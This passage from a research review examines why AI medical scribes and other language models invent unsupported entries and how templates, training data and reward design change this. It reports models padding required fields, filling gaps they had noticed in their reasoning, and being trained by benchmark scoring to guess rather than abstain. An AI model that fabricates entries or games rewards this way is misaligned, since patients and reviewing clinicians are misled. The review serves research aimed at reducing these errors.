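| Minimum enforced by the decoder | 82.4% | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" permitted | 30.0% | 51.0% |

The left-hand column is closer to an examination form, where each field needs one value and the source may have none. In that column, showing the minimum raised the rate by 7 percentage points, and enforcing it raised the rate by almost 48. Much of the second increase follows from the test's design, since the decoder could not produce an empty list. The minimum made no such difference on documents that already held enough items, so the model added the extra entries because it had to fill slots for which the document had nothing.

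The last row seems to contradict *PhantomFill*, where most open-weight models ignored the escape value. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. Both studies included the two smallest, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B. In the newer study, these still padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists even when "N/A" was available, which fits Usman's results for them. The larger models brought the average down. In *PhantomFill*, too, the largest open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, used the escape value more than the other open-weight models did. But Barali and Paudel also told the models in words to use "N/A" for unavailable information, so model size may not be the whole explanation.

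They also let some models write out their reasoning before answering. This made Qwen3.5-9B pad more often, raising the share of lists with too many entries from 43–47% to 81–83%. A search for set phrases found mentions of the shortage in the reasoning for nearly nine out of ten of its padded outputs. This is better evidence that a model can detect a gap and fill it anyway than the unused escape values are, but it comes from one model, and nobody read the reasoning by hand.

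Many applications add a third pressure by sending any output that breaks the schema back to the model with the error message. When Barali and Paudel did this once for every list that was too short, the share of those lists with more entries than the document supported rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model.

Most of the padding was real text from the document put in the wrong place, like the sign-off in the email. When the model was shown a minimum number of entries, about half of the extra entries would pass a check that each entry occurs in the source. The invented examinations in telephone notes look similar, since most were the patient's own description moved under the examination heading. A required examination field could lead a model to make that error without adding any new clinical content, because the patient's words are the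 closest material available. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment on a scribe has tested it.

Barali and Paudel's study supports the general claim that a form can cause false entries. But they tested no closed commercial models and no closed lists of options, so their study doesn't check the most striking result in *PhantomFill*, GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%.

### Function calls with a missing argument

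Models book flights or trade shares by calling functions. The model writes the function's name and a value for each argument, such as a date and a destination, and other software carries out the call. A required argument is like a required field on a form, and the user may not have supplied its value.

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The model filled in Apple and added its stock. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added that as well, and Apple stayed on the list.

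*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ask for a required value when the user hasn't given it. It used 200 conversations from a public benchmark whose designers had removed such a value from what the user said, so the right response was to ask for it. The benchmark's own grader checks only whether the system ends up in the right state, not whether the model asked.

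| Model | Asked the user | Passed the benchmark's grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.5% | 22.0% |

The model with the best pass rate in the table, xLAM-2-70b, almost never asked, so at least 66% of its conversations passed without a question. In one example, a model entered the made-up value "my_token". The benchmark supplied the real value in the next turn, the model used it, and the grader flagged no error. A conversation without a question doesn't always contain an invented value, because a model can also skip the call. The rates of asking are somewhat overstated, since they include questions at any point in the conversation. Counting only questions in the turn with the missing value lowers Qwen3-8B's rate from 84% to 66%.

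General ability doesn't explain how often a model asks. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5 but asked less than half as often. The xLAM and Hammer models, which are specially trained in function calls, asked least. Zhao and colleagues plausibly attribute the pattern to how developers trained each family, but they ran no training experiment to confirm it.

A model can also behave differently from one kind of form to another. Anthropic's *Define tools* warns that the company's Haiku models "may infer missing parameters", and recommends Opus for ambiguous requests because Opus asks for clarification when needed. Yet Haiku 4.5 refused all 40 required forms in *PhantomFill*.

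Checking the format of a call catches few bad values. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that only 2.1% of failed calls by seven leading models broke the schema. The rest followed the schema but had the wrong content.

Many of those wrong values instead arose because the model lost track of the right value, which was available. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) reports that just restating earlier values at each step raised GPT-5's success rate on multi-step tasks from 62.5% to 81.3%. Such reminders can't help when nobody has supplied the value.

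*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring unsupported values in ordinary conversations. An LLM judge applied the rule that the conversation must explicitly mention each argument's value. It accepted between 36% and 72% of the arguments that older models wrote, but only 83% of those in the human-written reference calls, so a strict reading of "explicitly" accounts for part of the shortfall.

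A scribe has less chance of recovering from an invented value than these systems do. It usually writes after the visit, when it has nobody to ask, so it has to mark a blank instead. An invented account number may cause an error message, and the user may then supply the real one. An invented "abdomen soft" causes no error and stays in the note unless the reviewing doctor corrects it.

### From required fields to headings

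A typical medical note is prose under headings, a much looser format than a JSON form. The format doesn't set any token's probability to zero, so a model can write "not documented" after the heading "Examination". In many products it could presumably also leave the section out. A heading can still raise the number of invented findings in two ways.

The simpler way is that a heading creates an opportunity. For a visit without an examination,

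P(invented finding) = P(section appears) × P(finding | section appears)

Suppose a model without a template writes an examination section for 20 of 100 telephone visits and enters a finding in half of those sections. Ten notes contain an invented examination. If a template puts the heading in all 100 notes and the model still enters a finding half the time, the number rises to 50. The increase would be smaller if, without the template, the model wrote the section mainly when the patient's story suggested a finding.

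The heading also makes the model more likely to write findings next, because findings usually follow that heading in human-written notes. An instruction to complete every section would strengthen this effect, much as the schema in the prompt did for the extraction models.

A prompt's wording alone can change what commercial models report. Barali and Paudel cite an experiment by Yang in which GPT and Claude models looked for errors in passages of learner English, with prompts that stated an error count. When the stated count rose from two below the true count to two above it, the number of errors the models reported rose by 82% to 94% of that increase. The number reported by Gemini models barely changed. A stated count is a stronger cue than a heading, so the experiment shows only that the pressure doesn't depend on JSON.

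The evidence from forms is also a reason to expect models to invent less in prose. GPT-5.5 used the free-text field to write that it had no quote, and its prose answers about the posts were almost always honest. A scribe built on a model like that might handle an empty examination section well. Changing the format would not be enough for a scribe built on a model like Sonnet 4.6, which invented a reaction in 98% of its prose answers.

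A note that looks like prose may also have started as a form. A vendor can have the model fill in a JSON field for each section, then display the result as a document. The model can still write "not documented" in a free-text field, but not in a blood pressure or temperature field that requires a number. Vendors rarely disclose these details, so outsiders don't know which experiment in this section most closely matches a given scribe.

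In the only template comparison in the census of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues had Scribe A write each note with two templates and found similar error rates, 0.447 errors per note with one and 0.461 with the other. But neither template produced a verified case of an examination invented for a telephone visit, or of an invented or corrupted vital sign, so the comparison can't show whether a heading causes these errors.

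The totals also combine every kind of error, so two templates could produce different mistakes and still have the same total. For example, diagnoses that Scribe A left out accounted for 30 findings with one template and 23 with the other, although a gap of that size could easily be chance. The comparison could show the effect of headings only if the product was one that invents examinations, and one template required an examination entry while the other didn't.

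More structure doesn't always lead to more invention, either. In experiments by Asgari and colleagues, a structured prompt produced far fewer hallucinations than a method that first listed separate facts. But the experiments changed several things at once, so, like the two templates, they don't isolate the effect of a heading.

The missing experiment would test one scribe with three templates on the same recordings of telephone visits in which no examination took place. The first template would have no examination heading, the second would have the heading but allow the scribe to leave it out, and the third would require an entry under it. If the heading is the cause, invented examinations should rise from the first template to the third, while errors unrelated to the heading, such as a wrong dose, should stay about the same. A hospital could run this test without the vendor's help if the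 product lets users edit their templates.

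## Training examples that contain blanks

A form that accepts "not documented" helps only if the model is likely to write it. Fine-tuning can make it likely, because a fine-tuned model imitates its target notes, including any blanks they contain. A developer can add the blanks in three steps:

1. Compare each human-written note with its transcript and find the lines that the transcript does not support.
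2. Delete those lines, or replace them with a marked blank.
3. Fine-tune the model on the edited notes.

The edit in step 2 determines what kind of blank the model learns. In the earlier example of 100 visits in which nobody mentions the ears, 60 of the human-written notes contain "ears normal" and 40 have no line about ears.

| Edit to the 100 notes | What they then contain | What the model writes, picking the likeliest |
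|---|---|---|
| None | 60 "ears normal", 40 no line | "Ears normal" |
| Delete the unsupported lines | 100 no line | No line |
| Replace them with "ears: not documented" | 60 marked blanks, 40 no line | "Ears: not documented" |
| Replace them, and add the entry to the other 40 | 100 marked blanks | "Ears: not documented" |

The third edit works here only because most of the doctors had written the line. If only 40 had, the notes would contain 40 marked blanks and 60 silent gaps, and the model would leave a silent gap every time. To get marked blanks reliably, the developer also has to add them to the notes where the doctor left the line out.

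Cleaning can work even if it is incomplete. If the developer finds and deletes only 20 of the 60 lines, "ears normal" remains in 40 of the 100 notes and the model stops writing it. But if 90 notes had contained the line, deleting a third of them would leave 60, and the model would still write it in every note. The most common normal findings therefore need the most thorough cleaning.

Some of the deleted lines will be true, so the doctor will have to enter those findings at review.

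### Cleaning hospital summaries

In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) compared human-written summaries of hospital stays with the notes staff had written during each stay. The records came from a public American dataset, and the notes averaged 703 sentences per stay. The researchers counted a summary sentence as supported if all its medical terms appeared in the notes and its overall meaning was close to that of the best-matching sentences there. Of about a million summary sentences, 59% were unsupported by this measure.

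Developers of news summarisers had usually discarded poorly supported examples, but doing so here would have removed much of the training data. Adams and colleagues rewrote the unsupported sentences instead. To build a rewriting model, they had one model corrupt supported sentences with other medical terms, then trained a second model to restore the originals using the source as a guide. The second model then wrote ten versions of each unsupported sentence, and software picked one.

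They trained a summariser on each version of the data. In the table, "invented terms" is the share of medical terms in the model's summaries with no match in the source. "Coverage" is the share of the human summary's supported terms that also appear in the model's summary.

| Training summaries | Invented terms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Unsupported terms ignored when computing the loss | 33.8% | 47.7% |
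| Poorly supported summaries discarded | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with the closest source sentence | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten, staying close to the source | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Discarding examples halved the inventions but slightly reduced coverage, while rewriting them nearly eliminated inventions and raised coverage. Excluding the unsupported terms from the loss barely helped, probably because the words around them stayed in the training data. A model that learns to write "was given" still has to write something next, even when the drug name is missing. Similarly, a developer who excludes only the word "normal" from the loss would still train a scribe to write "Ears:", which it would then have to follow with something.

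The automatic scores somewhat overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the method chose its sentences with measures similar to those used for scoring. A clinician who rated summaries for ten patients saw less difference between rewriting and discarding. On a five-point scale, average consistency with the source was 1.5 for the model trained on original summaries, 3.2 after discarding and 3.5 after rewriting. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7 with rewriting.

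The rewriting model also left no blanks. One original sentence said that a patient with a cough had received two cough medicines that the source didn't mention. The rewritten sentence kept the cough but replaced the medicines with a fact from the source, that the patient was on a breathing machine. Such replacements suit a summary, where the reader doesn't expect a fixed list of items. In an examination section, replacing an invented "abdomen soft" with a supported finding would remove the invention but leave the reader guessing about the abdomen.

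Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller training set, cleaned by hand, in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. Two medical students checked 100 discharge summaries that doctors had written for patients and found 286 unsupported or wrong statements. Many of these may have been true, since the students checked them against only one section of the hospital record. The work took each student 30 hours, plus 6 hours to settle disagreements. The team removed or replaced all 286 statements, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B, an open model, on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones.

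| Model and examples | Inventions and errors per summary | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the training examples cut the number of facts Llama invented by 40% without making it omit more. Unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medications from 9 to 1. But the test had only 20 patients, and the number of errors varied widely between them. If we treat the two sets of summaries as independent, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

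Judging by the GPT-4 results, cleaning the examples may mostly undo the damage from imitating uncleaned ones. Five uncleaned examples raised the number of errors in 20 summaries from 9 to 14 (0.45 to 0.70 per summary), and cleaning the examples lowered it to 8. These counts are small, but a later study found a larger effect of the same kind.

### Imitation compared with preference training

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used the discharge-summary benchmark from Hegselmann and colleagues with a newer and smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. The model's summaries contained 29 inventions and errors when it was only prompted, and 57 after it was fine-tuned on summaries written by clinicians. Unsupported procedures alone rose from 2 to 11. The fine-tuned model also wrote more fluently, so a reader judging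 by style would have thought it had improved.

The researchers then tried preference training, which shows a model two versions of a document and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Software flagged unsupported statements in the model's own summaries, and the model revised them. Each original and its revision became a training pair. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8, leaving a total of 15. Correcting a contradiction requires supplying the right value, which a model that has learned only to leave things out will not do.

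Radiology has a closer parallel to the invented examination. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, so a model trained on their reports learns to write "unchanged" even when it has received only one image. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to remove such comparisons from nearly 20,000 reports. It changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and deleted lines that contained only a comparison.

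Fine-tuning on the edited reports did not meaningfully reduce the false comparisons. Preference training on pairs of original and edited reports reduced them by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, with little effect on clinical accuracy. The fine-tuning test was weak, however, because GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the comparisons from the training reports. Banerjee and colleagues also fine-tuned with the same very small learning rate as in preference training, which may have changed the model too little.

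Another option, besides cleaning the targets, is to have the model list terms from the source before it writes each sentence. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) found that two newer fine-tuned models, Mistral and Zephyr, were still highly prone to inventing medical terms. Listing the source terms first reduced the inventions and improved coverage.

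### Questions that the passage does not answer

Researchers were training models on questions with missing answers long before AI scribes. SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 collection of reading-comprehension questions, includes some that people wrote about passages that don't answer them, and the correct output for these is to abstain. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these questions were harder for models than ones generated by software.

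The collection is still in use and still difficult for some models. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) trained models from the open Qwen3 and Llama families on it. They correctly abstained 71.6% and 73.0% of the time, more often than the stronger models they had learned from.

R-Tuning, a 2024 method, trains a model to express uncertainty when a question is beyond its own knowledge. A scribe's training data may cover abdomens in detail, but it can't show whether anyone pressed on this patient's abdomen. Training therefore has to teach the scribe to leave a blank when the transcript lacks that information, and the most direct way is to vary the transcript.

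### Pairs that differ only in the evidence

If a doctor examined the abdomen during a visit and described it aloud, a developer can make several training examples from the visit by changing only that part of the transcript.

| Abdominal examination in the transcript | Target entry |
|---|---|
| "I'm going to press on your tummy. It's nice and soft." | Soft |
| Both sentences cut | Not documented |
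| Only the second sentence cut | Examined, result not documented |
| Both sentences cut, and "I won't examine your tummy today" added | Not examined |

The last two rows keep the model from treating every gap the same way. The last row needs the added sentence because "not examined" is a claim that the transcript must support.

The first two rows form the basic pair, and a short calculation shows why the model needs both. Let q be the probability it gives to "soft", with the remaining 1 − q going to "not documented". If the model ignores the evidence, q is the same for both transcripts, and its loss on the pair is

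L(q) = −ln q − ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = 0.5, where it equals 1.39. A model that uses the evidence can bring the loss close to 0 by giving each target a probability close to 1, so training on the pair rewards reading the transcript. If training used only the full transcript, the loss would be −ln q, and the model could bring it to zero by always writing "soft". With only the cut transcript, it could do so by always leaving a blank.

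Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, saw both failures in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, which answered questions from documents. Each training question had three versions: one with documents containing the answer, one with the same documents plus misleading ones, and one with only the misleading documents, for which the target answer was "Insufficient information." They trained the model on 2,147 such sets and tested it on 863 other questions.

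| Training | Correct when the evidence was there | Answered when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt asked for abstention | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Answers only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Abstentions only | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, plus abstentions on unrelated documents | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Answers and abstentions on matched documents | 66.1% | 0% |

Matched training removed every unsupported answer without measurably reducing accuracy, and did the same for two other open models. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* describes the danger of abstention-only training in mathematics.

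According to that 2026 paper, fine-tuning a model directly on unsolvable problems labelled only "I don't know" would teach it to give that reply to everything. The paper's training set therefore includes written reasoning for each unsolvable problem, and more than twice as many solvable problems as unsolvable ones.

The row for unrelated documents matters most for a scribe. A model can recognise an unrelated document by its topic, without checking whether it contains the answer. If all the blank abdomen entries in a training set came from visits about sprained ankles, a scribe could learn to leave the abdomen blank for ankle injuries and still write "soft" for every patient with stomach pain, whether or not the clinician examined them. The blanks need to come from visits in which a reader would expect an abdominal finding.

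Zhang and colleagues give a related reason to cut as little as possible. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal state, whether a passage answered a question. Some classifiers learned from unanswerable questions with their passages intact, and others from the same questions with the passages deleted. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, classifiers trained with the passages ranked them correctly 94.7% of the time for one model and 93.4% for another, compared with 92.3% and 90.4% for those trained without them. But when the classifiers decided which of the model's answers to keep, those trained with the passages kept more answers to unanswerable questions. The study didn't train the models' written output, so it only indirectly supports leaving the rest of the examination in place.

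Matched training also has a limit. When Li and colleagues left one relevant document in place but removed the others needed for the answer, their trained model still answered 83% of the time. Similarly, a scribe might write "soft" after hearing the doctor announce the abdominal examination but not the result, so the third row of the abdomen table belongs in the training set.

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, included partial evidence in training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on four versions of each question, in which the evidence gave the answer no support, partial support, enough support or more than enough. The model abstained in 93.4% of the cases with too little evidence, a figure that combines the unsupported and partial versions. It favoured answering in 83.3% of the cases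 where the evidence had just become sufficient. A comparison model trained in the style of R-Tuning did so in only 57.0%, so it would have omitted many supported findings.

### When the finding survives the cut

A training pair is mislabeled if the removed fact also appears elsewhere in the transcript. Suppose the doctor says "your tummy's soft" during the examination and later explains, "Your belly felt soft, so I'm not worried about your appendix." If the developer cuts only the first sentence, the transcript still supports "soft" but the target is "not documented", so the example trains the model to omit a supported finding.

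Suppose 20 of 100 cut transcripts have this fault. The training set then includes 120 transcripts that support "soft", and the target is blank in 20 of them. Those 20 are also the only ones in which the finding appears just once, in passing. The model could learn to ignore findings mentioned only in the doctor's explanation, and then omit them from real notes.

Sato and colleagues reject any set of examples in which the supposedly insufficient evidence still reveals the answer. A scribe developer would need to search the whole transcript for other mentions of the removed examination, in everyday as well as medical language, and either cut them all or drop the pair. Indirect traces matter too, because a patient's "ouch" that remains in the transcript is evidence that somebody pressed on something.

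### Requests that lack a required value

Developers of function-calling models can avoid the problem by generating the function call before the user request. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) first generate a function call with all its arguments. They then choose one or more required arguments to withhold and have a language model write a user request without them. For example, "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow" has no destination, so the right response is to make no call yet.

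A model fine-tuned on the full dataset was about 7 percentage points more accurate on a public benchmark than models trained on equally large datasets built with two other methods. Most of the dataset served other purposes, such as varying the wording of requests, so the gain can't be attributed to the missing arguments.

The same method could produce visits for training a scribe. A developer would start from a list of examination findings, withhold the abdominal finding, and have a model write the conversation from the rest. The withheld finding would be less likely to remain elsewhere in the transcript, because it was never in the conversation. But the model could add a normal abdominal finding on its own, so the developer would still have to check the transcript. Invented conversations are also tidier than real ones, and a scribe trained only on them might not handle half-finished sentences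 or barely audible findings.

### A fine-tuned scribe that never wrote "not documented"

Fine-tuning on ordinary notes can leave a model that marks no blanks, as *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, October 2026) shows. The study compared two scribes on 250 synthetic conversations, with the same prompt for both. One was Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on a single consumer computer, fine-tuned on 9,250 conversations with reference notes. The stronger baseline was GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with no fine-tuning.

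GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 3.44 "not documented" entries per note, and the small model wrote none. In one published example, GPT-4.1 marked the medical history, allergies, social and family history, and vital signs as not documented. The small model's note on the same conversation had no lines for them.

The headings are the best evidence that the small model learned this style from its training notes. The prompt specified full headings such as "Subjective", and GPT-4.1 used them in every note. The small model wrote "S:" in all 250, as the reference notes do, so fine-tuning had overridden an explicit instruction.

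The prompt was less clear about blanks. It suggested "Not documented" for a missing chief complaint but told the model to omit absent data in the section containing the examination. The small model left out the vital signs, so it arguably followed the prompt more closely than GPT-4.1 did. The study also has no results for Gemma without fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effect of the training notes from that of the model's size.

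Leaving a line out is different from inventing one, so the zero shows only that the small model didn't mark its blanks, not how often it filled them with normal findings.

The study's accuracy scores don't settle that either. After both models had revised their drafts in response to an LLM judge, their scores were close, at 98.4% for the small model and 99.2% for GPT-4.1. But unsupported statements don't lower the score if the judge classes them as ordinary documentation, which includes pertinent negatives. The judge could therefore count an unsupported "lungs clear" as a reasonable assumption rather than an invented finding. The small model's final drafts contained more unsupported claims that the judge rated critical (13, against 1 for GPT-4.1), but Fatehi and colleagues don't report how many concerned examinations.

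A general-purpose model may already mark blanks, then stop marking them after a vendor fine-tunes it on notes that have no marked blanks. The vendor can easily check for this by counting the marked blanks in the model's output before and after fine-tuning.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to train a scribe specifically to leave unperformed examinations blank, though some ordinary training set-ups come close. The prompt for the scribe task in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) requires sections for vital signs and physical examination and permits only information stated in the visit, but it doesn't specify what to write under those headings when there was no examination.

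The missing experiment would fine-tune four copies of one model on the same visits, with the same template and prompt:

| Copy | Target notes |
|---|---|
| A | The doctors' notes as written |
| B | Unsupported examination findings deleted |
| C | "Not documented" in every examination field that the transcript doesn't support |
| D | As C, plus matched versions of the visits with examination passages cut |

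Copy D would be trained on more examples than the other copies, so the others should be given additional ordinary visits to make up the difference. Otherwise, any advantage for D could come from the extra training.

The test set would include visits with spoken examinations, visits with examinations announced without a result, and visits with no examination, such as the telephone consultations in the PriMock57 recordings that Fox and colleagues used. The developer would have to keep the PriMock57 recordings out of the training data.

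For each copy, the researchers would report the invention rate, the omission rate and the share of unsupported fields marked as blank. If deleting unsupported lines is enough to stop inventions, B should invent about as rarely as C and D, but without marking its blanks. If the model also needs to see the evidence change, D should invent less than C, particularly in visits about stomach pain. A higher omission rate for D would suggest that it had learned to leave blanks too readily, or that some of the cuts had left findings in place.

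The test also needs enough unsupported fields. Even if a copy invented nothing in 300 independent fields, its true invention rate could be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a scribe with ten unsupported fields per note would put an invented finding in about one note in ten.

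## Rewards that make a blank worth more than a guess

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the blanks in its target notes. Reinforcement learning teaches it to leave a blank only if a blank scores higher than a guess, which never happens under the most common scoring rules.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. They show that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the student believes about the answer, because a guess may gain a point and can't lose one. Nine of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they examined grade this way. In the tenth, a model grades answers on a ten-point scale, and the rubric may still put "I don't know" below an answer with some invented content. Developers want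 high benchmark scores, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

The remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

The blank earns 0, so answering is better when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

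Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state this threshold in the instructions for each question, but instructions alone seem to achieve little. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports telling 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer carried a penalty of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The penalty probably has to be part of the training to change this behaviour.

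### Rewarding truth and rewarding support

A penalty for wrong answers works well when guesses are usually wrong. One of Kalai and colleagues' examples is a person's birthday, which a random guess gets right about once in 365 tries. Even a penalty of a hundredth of a point then makes a blank the better choice. But most examination findings are normal, so a guess of "normal" is usually right.

Nobody touched the sore-throat patient's abdomen, but suppose, for illustration, 95% of such patients have a soft one. A reward for truth depends on whether the abdomen really was soft, while a reward for support depends on whether the transcript contains a result from an abdominal examination, and this transcript contains none.

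| Penalty L | Expected reward for "soft", scored for truth | Reward for "soft", scored for support | Reward for "not documented" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.50 | −9 | 0 |
| 19 | 0 | −19 | 0 |
| 29 | −0.50 | −29 | 0 |

If training rewards true findings, the model does better by inventing a finding than by leaving a blank until the penalty exceeds 19. Rewarding supported findings instead makes the blank better at any penalty above zero.

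For a finding that is normal in 99% of patients, the penalty for a false entry would have to exceed 99 times the reward for a true one to make guessing "normal" score worse than a blank, which scores zero. Rewarding truth therefore does least to discourage the guesses most likely to be right, such as normal ears in a patient with stomach pain. Emergency doctors in Berdahl and colleagues' study often recorded such examinations without doing them.

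A very high penalty also makes the model omit real findings, because it applies to every field. Suppose the doctor mumbles "chest sounds fine" and the model is 90% sure of the words. At a penalty of 20, the model should write a finding only if it is more than 95% sure, so it should leave the lungs blank. With a reward for support and a penalty of 1, it should write the mumbled finding and still leave the abdomen blank, since the doctor never examined it.

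The model also has a better chance of learning from a reward for support. It can't tell from the transcript which 5 of the 100 patients have abnormal abdomens, but it can learn to recognise that the transcript has no abdominal result. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so their framework doesn't cover an unsupported "abdomen soft" that happens to be true, as it would be for 95 of the 100 patients.

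A developer can't check whether a finding is true unless an observer was in the room. Developers usually rely on the doctor's note instead, which may itself contain findings from examinations nobody did. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a scribe model trained by reinforcement learning with a score for medical concepts as the reward. If the score compares each draft with a reference note, as such scores usually do, the model gets credit for "abdomen soft" whenever the doctor wrote it, even if nothing in the transcript supports it.

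Some rewards for filling in forms favour an entry over a blank even more strongly. In *Extract-0* (2025), any output that lacks a required field receives zero reward. A model therefore loses as much reward by omitting one required field as by getting every value wrong, although an explicit null might avoid this penalty if the form permits it.

*EAGER* (2026), which trains models to pick out events from text, comes closer to rewarding support. Part of its reward depends on whether each extracted phrase appears word for word in the source. A scribe would need a different check, for two reasons:

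- An output that reports no events earns zero on this part of the reward, the same as one whose phrases are all fabricated. After a telephone visit with no examination, a correct blank would score no better than an invented finding.
- A word-for-word match would reject "erythematous" when the doctor said "red", but would accept the patient's own description of a rash under the examination heading.

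Judging properly whether a statement is supported therefore requires a reader, usually an LLM judge during training, and the model will learn to write whatever the judge accepts. If a developer based the reward on the lenient rules that Chiranthan describes, it would train the scribe to add "in no acute distress" when nobody had said it.

### Four drafts of one field

Most of the experiments with such rewards use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several drafts for the same input, and a scorer gives each one a reward. The software then calculates how much better or worse each draft did than the rest of its group:

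advantage = (draft's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more probable and drafts with a negative advantage less probable. If every draft in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose the model writes four drafts of the abdomen field. Two contain "not documented" and two contain an invented finding, which the scorer counts as wrong. A binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A ternary reward adds a middle level of 0 for abstaining.

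| Reward | Two blanks | Two inventions | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −1 each | −1 each | −1 | 0 | None |
| Ternary | 0 each | −1 each | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 for the blanks, −1 for the inventions |

The binary reward gives no reason to prefer the blanks, whereas the ternary reward makes them more probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward for truth even less suitable, because it cancels out the size of the penalty. With a penalty of L, the average reward in this group is −L/2 and the standard deviation is L/2, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. Suppose nobody examined the abdomen in 100 visits, and 95 of the patients happened to have a soft abdomen. In those 95 visits, a reward for truth gives "soft" an advantage of +1 and the blank −1. In the other five, the signs are reversed but the advantages are no larger. So 95 visits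 train the model to invent a finding and only five train it to leave a blank, even if the penalty is 100.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for question answering. When few drafts in a group attempt an answer, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1 under GRPO, so the threshold for answering moves to 50%. Variants that subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation preserve the penalty. A reward for support doesn't depend on this choice, because "soft" scores lower than the blank in all 100 visits.

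### What ternary rewards did in question answering

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small open models on factual questions with the ternary reward from the four-draft example. An LLM judge compared each answer with the known one. In one version of the test, the model also received retrieved documents, which makes the task more like a scribe's work from a transcript. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in that version.

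| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt allowed abstention | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The ternary reward more than halved the wrong answers and raised the share of correct ones. The binary reward produced the most correct answers but nearly eliminated abstention. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

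A few of the questions offered two options, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", as a form might offer "normal" and "abnormal". Wrong answers on these fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, but abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the improvement came from choosing the right option more often, which a scribe can't do for an abdomen that nobody examined.

Even when the model had documents available, Wei and colleagues rewarded it for matching the known answer, not for giving an answer the documents supported. A model that ignored the documents and remembered the answer would get the full reward. This matters little when answers are hard to guess, but it would matter a great deal for the findings of an abdominal exam, which are easy to guess.

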